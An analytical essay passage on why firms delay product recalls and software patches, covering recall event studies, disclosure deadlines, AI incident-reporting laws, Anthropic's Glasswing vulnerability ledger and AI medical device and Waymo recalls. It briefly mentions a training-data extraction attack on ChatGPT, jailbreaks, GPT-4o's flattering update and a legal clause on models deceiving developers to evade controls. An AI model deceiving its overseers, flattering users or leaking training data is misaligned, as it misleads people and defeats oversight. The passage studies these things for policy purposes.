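According to MacEwan University (2021), a follow-up study by Muralidharan, Bapuji and Hora found that toys with severe hazards took longer to recall if the firm had recalled products before, if the defect was in the design, or if the toy was expensive. Muralidharan thinks firms with past recalls are slower because they remember what those recalls cost. He says the opposite is true in the car industry, where experienced firms tend to recall severe defects quickly. If he is right about both industries, experience with recalls doesn't reliably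 make a firm faster.

### What share prices can reveal

The theories of delay assume that a recall costs the firm more than the repair bill. Researchers often estimate this cost with an *event study*, which compares a firm's share price around the announcement with what it would probably have been otherwise. From earlier trading they estimate how the share usually moves with the market, and then calculate the *abnormal return* on each day:

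abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose a firm is worth $20 billion, α is zero and β is 1.2. On the day it announces a recall, the market falls by 1% and its shares fall by 3%. The shares would have fallen by 1.2% anyway, so the abnormal return is −1.8%, a loss of $360 million. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days allows for news that leaks early or that investors absorb slowly.

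Researchers can't learn much from one company's share price after a recall, because share prices move for many other reasons. If unrelated news typically moves a share by 2% a day, it will move it by about 6.6% over eleven days, enough to hide the effect of most recalls. Averaging over 800 independent recalls reduces that noise to about 0.2%. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) studied 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, devices and consumer goods in a draft of *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*. The recalling firms lost an average of 1.72% of their value over eleven days, or about $286 million each. Their main suppliers lost 1.23%, and rivals also lost slightly, perhaps because investors expected tighter rules for the whole industry.

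Other samples give weaker results. In a student essay on 1,165 car recalls, Guo found an average loss too small to distinguish from zero. Kini and colleagues kept only recalls with a reliable announcement date in the press, so they probably studied more newsworthy ones. Carmakers also recall cars so often that many recalls may hardly be news.

An event study works best when the date of the event is unrelated to the firm's other news. Recalls don't fit this condition well, because the firm largely chooses when to announce them. Suppose a recall would lower a share price by 3%, and the firm announces it together with good results that raise the price by 2%. The measured loss is then 1%. If many firms time recalls this way, the average measured loss understates what recalls cost. It also understates the cost if investors learned of the defect from a public investigation months earlier. Astvansh,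 Ball and Josefy point out that researchers have generally taken recall dates as given, and suggest using awareness dates to test that assumption.

Comparing fast recalls with slow ones can also create the opposite bias, making delay look more harmful than it is. Eilert and colleagues found that share prices fell more the longer a carmaker took to issue a recall, and Jayachandran concludes that firms should recall as soon as they know there is a real problem. But if worse defects take longer to investigate and cost more to fix, slow recalls would be followed by larger losses even if investors ignored the delay. Researchers can adjust for measured severity, but investors may know more about a defect than a regulator's severity category shows.

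### Waiting for a rival to go first

In August 2017 Ford recalled cars for leaking fuel tank valves. Within days, Honda announced a fuel tank recall and Chrysler an oil hose recall. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) examined 3,117 US recalls between 1966 and 2013 to see whether carmakers time recalls to follow one another.

Some bunching would happen by chance. Those recalls average one every 5.6 days, and if they arrived at random at a steady rate, about one gap in seventeen would still last 16 days or more. The researchers therefore used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event can make further events more likely for a while. In its basic form, the rate of recalls at time t is

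λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ θe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the rate expected without any influence from other recalls, tᵢ are the dates of earlier recalls by rivals, θ is how much each one raises the rate, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. If θ were zero, rivals' recalls would make no difference.

The researchers found that 73% of recalls fell into clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 recalls following the first. According to the Kelley School of Business, 31% of Toyota's recalls set off a cluster, compared with 5% to 9% for other firms. George Ball, one of the researchers, takes this to mean that firms like to hide behind a company with an excellent reputation for quality.

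Mukherjee and colleagues report that the first recall in a cluster brings a share-price penalty as much as 67% larger than those that follow. In the seven-day window with the widest gap, shares fell by an average of 0.89% after leading recalls and 0.22% after following ones. The first figure is about four times the second, so the published 67% may be a mistake for the difference of 0.67 percentage points. For a company worth $30 billion, that difference is about $200 million. The advantage of following shrinks as the cluster goes on, and the penalty for leading grows with the time since the last cluster ended.

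It's less clear that these firms were delaying. The US car data that Mukherjee and colleagues used didn't show when firms learned of defects. A follower might have delayed recalling cars it knew were defective until a rival's recall made its own less noticeable, or the rival's recall might have prompted it to check its own cars and act quickly. The second explanation is more plausible when the defects are alike, but only about a third of the clusters that began with a brake recall included another brake recall. This favours the first explanation, though a busy period at the regulator could also cause unrelated recalls to be issued together.

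Differences in defect severity could also explain the penalty for going first. A firm with a severe defect can't wait for other firms to issue recalls first, so the leaders may have had worse defects than the followers. In that case, a follower that had gone first would have lost less than the leaders did.

Even if the researchers are entirely right, hiding in the herd explains little of the average 282-day delay. Clusters are about 16 days apart, so a firm that was ready to recall would rarely have to wait more than a few weeks for one. The rest of the delay must have other causes, such as slow investigations or reluctance to recall at all.

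To discourage stalling, the researchers want NHTSA to collect the dates when firms learned of defects, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. According to the University of Notre Dame, they compared the two systems using FDA records of drug and device recalls from 2003 to 2012, in which firms had to state those dates. The dates let the FDA measure the actual delay, which should make stalling harder. The proposal is inexpensive and sensible, but drug and device firms differ from carmakers in many other ways, so comparing the agencies can't isolate the effect of one reporting rule. Firms could also respond by claiming they learned of a defect later than they did.

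In *Recall Campaign Timing*, Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025) used NHTSA data from 2010 to 2015 and found that waiting for competitors to go first helps a firm's performance, with diminishing returns, but that going first had sales advantages. Firms also did worse when more time passed between notifying the regulator and telling owners that a remedy was ready. Investors and car buyers may reward different things, and a developer that sells subscriptions might reasonably care more about the buyers.

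Researchers could now, in principle, run the same kind of study on a company whose main business is frontier AI, because Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its shares should be more sensitive to the withdrawal of a model than those of companies that were already listed, such as Google's parent Alphabet, which earn so much from other businesses that one withdrawal might not affect the price noticeably. But researchers need months of ordinary trading to estimate α and β, and one company will have few recalls to average over. They also can't use Anthropic's shares to study the government-ordered withdrawal of June 2026, because it came before the listing.

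### The people who decide

Medical product recalls offer a way to check whether delay depends on who runs the company, which it shouldn't if delay is purely a matter of engineering. The FDA records when a company became aware of a defect and grades each recall by how dangerous the defect is. Nearly all of these recalls are voluntary, which, as Ball writes in The Conversation, leaves managers a lot of discretion.

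*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball, Post and Ketchen, 2021) covers 4,271 recalls by 92 listed medical companies from 2002 to 2013. It mainly compares each company with itself as its board changed, to rule out permanent differences between firms as an explanation. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of women on the board was associated with recalls 16 days sooner for the most dangerous defects, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary. It was also associated with 30% more recalls for the least dangerous defects. According to a University of Notre Dame release, boards with women announced high-severity recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a 35% reduction. This implies that the all-male boards took about 80 days.

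Companies don't appoint directors at random. A company that is improving its safety practices might appoint more women and speed up its recalls in the same year, and comparing the company with its earlier self wouldn't remove that effect. The researchers ran further checks, including one for whether recalls were influencing board appointments instead. The result is better supported than a simple comparison between companies, but it's still a correlation between board appointments and recall speed, both of which a company chooses.

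Recalls also appear to take longer when the chief executive owns more of the company. Mukherjee, Ball, Darby and Ketchen studied 2,144 device recalls by 50 firms from 2002 to 2015. A 2% increase in the chief executive's ownership share was associated with a 26-day delay, according to the University of Illinois. Waiting three more weeks nearly doubled the average share-price penalty. This effect was strongest for severe defects and not significant for mild ones.

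Together, these results are odd. A chief executive who owns more of the company loses more when its shares fall, so if delay makes the fall worse, large owners should be the quickest to recall. Mukherjee thinks executives don't know that waiting backfires, and hopes the study will teach them. Another possibility is that waiting often succeeds, and researchers can't count those cases because no recall happens.

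In *The decision to recall*, Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) gave 167 product managers at a large device company hypothetical defects, varied the details, and asked whether they would recall the device. They then repeated the exercise with 986 people recruited online, according to HealthExec. Managers were more likely to recall a device if they understood the defect's root cause. They were less likely to recall it if a physician could spot the defect before using the device, because they trusted physicians to screen out the faulty ones, Medical Xpress reports. Managers who scored as more reflective also recalled less often, which Ball attributes to their wish for more information before deciding, according to DOTmed.

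Because the researchers set the details themselves, the experiment gives much better evidence of cause and effect than the recall records can. It is also further from real life, since the managers worked for one company and no patients or careers were at stake. The experiment measured whether they would recall a device, not how many days they would take.

The finding about physicians complicates the prediction that developers will recall models with visible defects faster than models with hidden ones. A visible defect is more likely to be exposed, which gives the developer a reason to act. But a developer that sells to hospitals or law firms may assume that its customers will check the model's answers, and so decide that an obvious error is safe to leave in place. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the people who notice the defect complain in public or quietly work around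 it.

Waiting to find the root cause makes more sense for a faulty device than for a bad AI update. A device maker that knows the cause can often recall one batch instead of every unit, and can avoid replacing one faulty part with another. A developer can roll back an update without knowing why the new version misbehaves, provided the old one didn't. If earlier versions have the same defect, the developer's position is closer to the device maker's, and wanting to understand the problem first could cause a long delay.

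### Defects that never become recalls

The delays measured above include only defects that led to a recall, so a defect that a firm knows about but never acts on doesn't affect the average. Suppose two carmakers each know of ten defects. One issues recalls for all ten, after 300 days on average. The other issues recalls for four, after 100 days on average, and hides the remaining six. The second carmaker looks three times as fast in the records.

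The same gap can make delay look unprofitable when it isn't. Suppose a firm has ten defects, and a prompt recall costs $50 million while a late one costs $100 million. Recalling promptly for all ten would cost $500 million. If the firm waits each time and six of the defects are never discovered, it spends $400 million on four late recalls. Researchers would see only those four recalls and conclude that waiting had cost the firm money, although it had saved $100 million. This may be why chief executives with large shareholdings wait, though no recall data set can confirm it.

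Recall counts have a similar weakness. Firms with more women on their boards issued more low-severity recalls, which the researchers interpreted as stricter rule-following because firms can often avoid recalling minor defects. But more defects would also produce more recalls. Although the researchers took product quality into account, nobody outside a firm has a full list of its defects.

Better evidence would come from following defects over time and counting those without a recall as still waiting for one. Damavandi and Astvansh's files partly allow this because they include investigations that ended without a recall (268 of the 577 that NHTSA closed). The cars in some of those 268 investigations were surely safe, and in other cases the investigators may have lacked the evidence to press the maker. The files don't show which cases were which, and they leave out any defect that NHTSA never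 investigated.

The reasons for the recorded delays are also hard to establish. Delays are longer for expensive toys, large recalls and severe car defects, as we would expect if firms delay because waiting is profitable. Car data also support the theory of Mao and colleagues. But the defects in each of these cases could also be harder to diagnose, which would delay an honest firm too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need something that changed the profit from waiting but not the difficulty of diagnosis, such as a new penalty that applied to only some makers.

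These records contain little about products that the maker can repair remotely. Tesla, which can now fix some faults by sending software to its cars, accounts for only ten of the 2,120 car recalls. Its average delay was 236 days, compared with 282 for the industry, but ten recalls are too few to show whether firms decide to recall sooner when the repair is easy.

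## How disclosure changes the speed of software fixes

For decades, software companies have repaired products remotely by sending users patches. Outsiders often find *vulnerabilities*, flaws that attackers can exploit, and report them to the vendor on a known date. Researchers can then track each vulnerability from that date even if the vendor never fixes it, which recall records rarely allow.

Patching an AI model is more like patching other software than replacing brake parts, but while a programmer can usually find and change the faulty lines, a model's developer often can't find what causes a bad behaviour and instead blocks the prompts that bring it out. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print memorised training text, including personal details.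 They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later, as is customary for software. A developer can add a filter to block that request within days, but the memorised text is still in the model.

### Does publicity speed up a patch?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether vendors patch sooner once a vulnerability is public. They combined records from CERT, a US centre that passes reports to vendors and normally publishes them after 45 days, with records from the security website SecurityFocus. Some flaws were therefore public from the start, while others stayed secret for weeks. In simplified form, a model of this kind is

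λ(t) = λ₀(t) × e^(βD(t) + γS)

where λ(t) is the chance that a patch appears on day t if none has appeared yet, λ₀(t) is the usual chance at that age, D switches from 0 to 1 when the flaw becomes public, and S is its severity. Unpatched flaws stay in the data as cases still waiting.

Publicly disclosing a flaw multiplied the daily chance of a patch by nearly two and a half. If secret flaws each have a 1% chance of being patched per day, half are still open after 69 days. At 2.5% per day, half are still open after about 27 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that keep their code private.

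*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, analysed flaws from 2001 to 2003 using some of Arora and colleagues' data. In the raw figures, public flaws stayed open longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches take 35% longer for privately reported flaws than for public ones.

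That conclusion appears to be backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch, so the 35% in the post's output would mean that privately reported flaws were patched faster. The printed coefficients also imply that the effect reversed over time. For a flaw of average severity, the daily chance of a patch after a private report was 2.8 times the chance after a public one in 2001, but only 0.7 times in 2003. The post describes the model's quality as very poor, and the published study deserves more weight. Still, the multiplier of two and a half comes from one period more than twenty years ago and may not hold for other vendors or years.

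Legislative pressure, like publicity, seems to make vendors patch faster. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found this pattern in a similar analysis, *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*.

### Severe flaws in software and in cars

Software vendors fix severe flaws sooner than less severe ones, but Eilert and colleagues found that carmakers take longer to recall cars when the defect is severe. The difference may be partly because the car study covered only defects that NHTSA investigated.

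There are also practical reasons to expect software fixes to differ from car recalls. A good vulnerability report shows how to reproduce the flaw, so the vendor starts with much of the diagnosis done, while a carmaker may have only a few crashes and a suspected defect. A patch for a severe flaw also needn't cost more than one for a mild flaw.

In the blog's output, doubling the severity score was associated with a 21% higher daily chance of a patch for public flaws in 2001 and 2003, but made almost no difference for private ones. Another possible reason is that vendors patch severe flaws faster mainly when customers and attackers can see them, but the model is too poor to establish this.

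AI defects could follow either pattern. A jailbreak is much like a software flaw, because it usually reaches the developer as a prompt that anyone can try. A model that sometimes gives vulnerable users harmful advice is closer to the car defect, because the developer has to work out how often this happens and why before it can fix the problem.

### Deadlines for disclosure

A vendor that expects a flaw to stay secret has little reason to fix it quickly, so security researchers often set a date on which they will publish the flaw. In the one-day rule for recalls, that deadline replaces h, the daily chance of exposure, with certain exposure on a known day.

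Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, now publishes the details of each flaw 90 days after telling the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the 90-day deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years. Because the deadline is counted from the day the vendor is told, a vendor can't gain time by prolonging its investigation, as a carmaker can under the five-day filing rule.

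In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) studied both attackers and vendors, and found that disclosing flaws immediately, before they were fixed, brought quick patches but also more attacks.

The value of keeping a flaw secret depends on whether attackers would have found it anyway. If the chance of that is 2% a month, there is a 6% chance that an attacker finds the flaw during three months of secrecy, a risk that may be worth taking to give the vendor time to fix it. At 30% a month the risk is 66%, and secrecy mostly keeps users from protecting themselves. Silvanovich argues that language models have moved software towards the second case. The models also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so Project Zero no longer gives users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the flaw.

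Vendors warned that they might fix a flaw with a deadline before a worse one that has none, and that vendors that can't meet a short deadline might stop trying. Partly for these reasons, Project Zero is shortening the period in steps.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software. From January 2027, it will give vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, instead of 90, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026). The company reports that different parties are finding the same bugs more often. Unlike Project Zero, it will still normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and it will negotiate when a fix needs longer, as with critical infrastructure.

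The two also disagree about severity. Silvanovich would give every flaw the same deadline because severity affects how much damage an attacker can do, not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. That is true, but expected harm depends on both. A better reason for a single deadline is that it avoids arguments over severity ratings.

### When finding outruns fixing

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that vendors and researchers had published 93,450 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 9 November, about twice the total for all of 2025. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

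The best public record of what happens next comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its strongest models. These are flaws in ordinary programs, not in AI models. VulnCheck, a security firm, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

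| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those, duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Valid, not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Valid, reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Valid, marked fixed | 217 |

On these figures, maintainers (the people who look after a piece of open-source software) had fixed about 4% of the valid flaws. Anthropic (2026) reports a higher rate on its own dashboard, about 12%, based on 629 known patches for 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the larger figure includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The 629 is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed, but it still leaves nearly nine in ten unfixed.

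Computers can search for flaws around the clock, but people do most of the later work. Someone has to reproduce each candidate flaw, judge its severity and check whether it is already known. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to confirm it, write a patch that breaks nothing else and release it. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

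When reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, the queue grows even if maintainers work as fast as before. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that in early September the ledger listed 2,096 reported flaws awaiting a fix, and Anthropic knew of 421 patches. Eight weeks later, 4,866 flaws were waiting and Anthropic knew of 629 patches. At 26 patches a week, clearing the reported flaws without a known patch would take more than three years, even with no new reports. The weekly rate is rough because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

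The average fix time can also be short while many flaws remain unpatched. In May 2026 Anthropic said that a serious flaw took about two weeks to fix, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. An average based on completed fixes leaves out the other 455, just as the average recall delay leaves out defects that never led to a recall.

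Some of the unfixed reports don't need a fix, though checking them still takes time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. According to KIberblick, curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly since 26 October, so those flaws no longer get a period of secrecy.

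AI developers could face the same problem if outsiders use AI to search their models for jailbreaks. Developers have more staff than a volunteer project and can patch hosted models directly, but thousands of queued reports would make it harder to notice the one that warrants a rollback. The awareness date would also be less meaningful, because a company may have received a report months before anyone there understood it.

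### Duties to report AI incidents

Vulnerability deadlines are mostly private rules, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have started requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to public authorities.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an appropriate authority such as the police |
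| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A similar list | 72 hours | A new office in the state Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
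| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as those used in hiring | Serious incidents, as above | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for widespread harm or disrupted infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |

The last of these duties has little practical effect yet, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

All four set a high bar. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o would not have been reportable under California's SB 53, and would have been reportable under the EU rules only if someone had linked it to serious harm. One item on SB 53's list doesn't require any injury. Developers must report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

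The deadlines also start at different points. Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the deadline ran from when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that made it reasonable to suspect one. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, with agreed amendments, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred. If regulators read it that way, the deadline will have the same weakness as the five-day rule for carmakers.

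None of these duties creates the equivalent of an awareness date, because they mostly cover incidents rather than defects. Suppose a developer learns in March that a prompt gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and in June someone uses the answer to kill sixty people. Under SB 53, the developer's 15 days to report start when it discovers the June attack. California's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, but the law doesn't require the date the developer first learned of the weakness. The FDA does require the equivalent date for recalls of drugs and devices.

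The EU code comes closer to requiring the date. It calls for the chain of events that led to the incident, which may include the date, as the chronologies that carmakers file with NHTSA do. Even if a report includes the date, researchers may never see it. California exempts its reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

### Reports from outside researchers

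*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws that borrows from software security. Outside researchers would report flaws on a standard form. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of harms, not only security problems, and promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer it might concern, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

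The form would record the system's version and when the researcher saw and reported the flaw. This would give each flaw a first-warning date, which differs from an awareness date but would be much harder for the developer to manipulate.

The proposal is voluntary and sets no general deadline for a fix. The deadlines that AI companies set for others also may not apply to their own models. For example, Anthropic's 30-day limit covers flaws it finds in other people's software, while a separate policy covers reports outsiders send to Anthropic, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

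Soon after Project Zero reports a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product and the date of the report, but withholds the technical details to avoid helping attackers. An AI coordination centre could do the same for models, which would let researchers measure how long developers take to respond to outside reports. The data would still leave out defects that a developer's own staff found first.

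## Recalls of AI medical devices and driverless cars

A developer that patches a chatbot usually doesn't have to tell a regulator, but US recall law already covers makers of driverless cars and of AI medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Their filings show which products they recalled and, for cars, how many received the remedy.

### Two studies of AI medical devices

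The FDA clears nearly all AI medical devices through its 510(k) route, which doesn't require the maker to test the device on patients first. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events in total, because a device could be recalled more than once and a recall that covered several devices counted once for each.

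Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the 182 recall events, and slow or lost functions caused another 44. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

The 43.4% figure is the share of recalls that came in a device's first year, and only about 3.4% of devices had a recall that early. The figure may also make recalls look earlier than they are, because the FDA cleared many of these devices recently. For example, any recall by November 2024 of a device cleared that January would fall within its first year.

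*Survival analysis* corrects for this. At each age, it counts only the devices that researchers can still observe and that have not yet been recalled. Suppose researchers follow 100 devices for a year and makers recall four. Of the other 96, only 50 are old enough to follow for a second year, and makers recall one. The estimated share without a recall after two years is 0.96 × 0.98, or 94.1%. Counting five recalls among 100 devices would put that share at 95%, which is too high because nearly half the devices were too new to follow for a second year.

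In Lee and colleagues' data, the share of devices without a recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The chance of a first recall was therefore about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two, and 0.9% a year over the two after that. So recalls come early, even after allowing for the recent devices. The falling rate doesn't mean that each device gets safer with age, since the worst devices may be recalled first.

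Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). If the chance of a recall were otherwise 3%, these odds ratios would correspond to chances of about 8% and 15%, respectively.

A second study gives weaker support for the link with clinical evidence. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024. Makers had recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. The researchers used a Weibull model, which in simplified form is

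h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the recall rate at age t, s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the rate rises or falls with age. The rate falls if k is below 1, and Lee and colleagues' survival figures would fit a k of about 0.6. As in the model of software patches, the last term multiplies the recall rate by e^β, the *hazard ratio*, if a device has some characteristic (x = 1).

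| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No information on clinical studies, compared with published studies | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Flagged by a European tool for monitoring devices on the market | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Flagged both by that tool and in the FDA's database of adverse events | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| Reports of incorrect use | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |

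Only one of these intervals excludes 1 (no difference), and only barely. Suppose that within five years makers recall 5% of devices with published studies. The estimate then implies that they recall about 7% of devices with no information, but anything from 4% to 17% is plausible. The paper concludes that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall, a stronger claim than the interval justifies.

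The two results are compatible, because the studies group the evidence differently and Ren and colleagues used a cautious method that pulls weak effects towards zero. Even close agreement wouldn't have meant much, since both studies draw on the FDA's list and must share most of their devices.

The link between recalls and adverse event reports is also hard to interpret, because reports can lead a maker to discover a defect, but news of a recall can also prompt hospitals to file reports.

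Both studies measure the time to recall from the date the FDA cleared the device, so they can't show whether makers delay after learning of a defect. The toy study, which counted from first sale, has the same limitation.

### Why listed companies have more recalls

Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too quickly. In support of this, 96.9% of the recalled devices from smaller publicly traded companies had no clinical validation, compared with 40% of those from private companies. But a few devices could produce that difference.

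A simpler explanation may be that some companies have more devices in use. The analysis adjusted for clinical validation, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for the number of units in use. Suppose two companies sell the same device with the same hidden defect, and each unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The first company has 100 units in use and a 1% chance of discovering the defect. The second has 5,000 units in use and a 39% chance, so it is much more likely to have a recall even though the product is identical.

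Listed companies may also have larger safety departments that find more defects, or they may reuse the same software in several products, so one fault leads to recalls of all of them. To distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the products are bad, researchers would need to know how many units are in use and for how many hours.

The same problem would affect any comparison of AI developers, because a rare fault will show up much sooner in a chatbot with 500 million users than in one with 50,000. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so a company that patches its devices quietly looks safer than one that reports every fix.

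### When the remedy is a download

A carmaker's legal duties are much the same whether it replaces a part or sends an *over-the-air update*, software that the car downloads by itself. It must describe the defect to NHTSA, offer a free remedy and write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days. It then reports how many vehicles have been remedied, each quarter for two years and annually for three more, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

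In December 2024, after years of objections from Tesla, NHTSA formally distinguished for the first time between over-the-air recalls and those that require a service visit, according to the trade newsletter DealershipGuy (2024). Even when the repair is already done, a recall filing is useful because it leaves a public record of the defect.

Carmakers now commonly fix recalled vehicles with over-the-air updates. According to NHTSA's annual recall report (2026), they resolved recalls at least partly this way for 6.8 million vehicles in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year. Tesla accounted for three quarters of the vehicles fixed this way in 2024 but less than a sixth in 2025, when Ford accounted for more than half.

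Recalls of automated driving systems, which drive without a human, are still rare. NHTSA's chart for 2022 to 2025 lists only four companies (Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox), and its scale stops at five recalls a year. By comparison, the agency oversaw 997 recalls of all kinds in 2025. Few companies run driverless cars, so these small numbers don't show that the cars are safe.

Physical repairs often never happen:

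| Recalls | Vehicles remedied | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| All recalls by major carmakers, 2010–2022 | 61% | 5 quarters |
| Remedy ready within 60 days | About 80% | 5 quarters |
| Remedy ready only after a year | About 50% | 5 quarters |
| General Motors recall of 60,154 vehicles with an over-the-air remedy | 95.4% | 8 quarters |
| Jaguar Land Rover recall of 6,422 vehicles with an over-the-air remedy | 94.3% | 8 quarters |

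The last two rates come from NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*. They fit what NHTSA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The officials said that over-the-air recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little (GAO, *Vehicle Safety*, 2024).

Owners of cars that need a new part have more reasons to put off the repair. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), about 40% of owners in surveys who hadn't had a recall repair blamed inconvenience, and one carmaker found that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not be getting its letters.

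However, the table exaggerates the advantage of remote remedies. Cars that can download software tend to be new, and owners of cars up to three years old complete about 87% of recalls anyway, so the fairer comparison is probably 95% with 87%. Physical recalls can also reach nearly every car if the law puts enough pressure on owners. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, which can explode, and reached 99.9%.

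A completion rate also counts only the vehicles that received the remedy, whether or not it worked. NHTSA can't independently check the makers' numbers. The agency treats repeat recalls and recalls with over-the-air remedies as high risk when it decides which to watch closely.

### Waymo in 2026

In June 2026 Waymo, the US driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled 3,871 of its taxis because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that this had happened at least 13 times. In several cases the cars had driven past signs closing the ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

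All the recalled vehicles had the software defect, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). A defect in shared driving software affects every car that runs it, unlike a bad batch of brake parts, which affects only some cars. Waymo described the problem as "an area of improvement".

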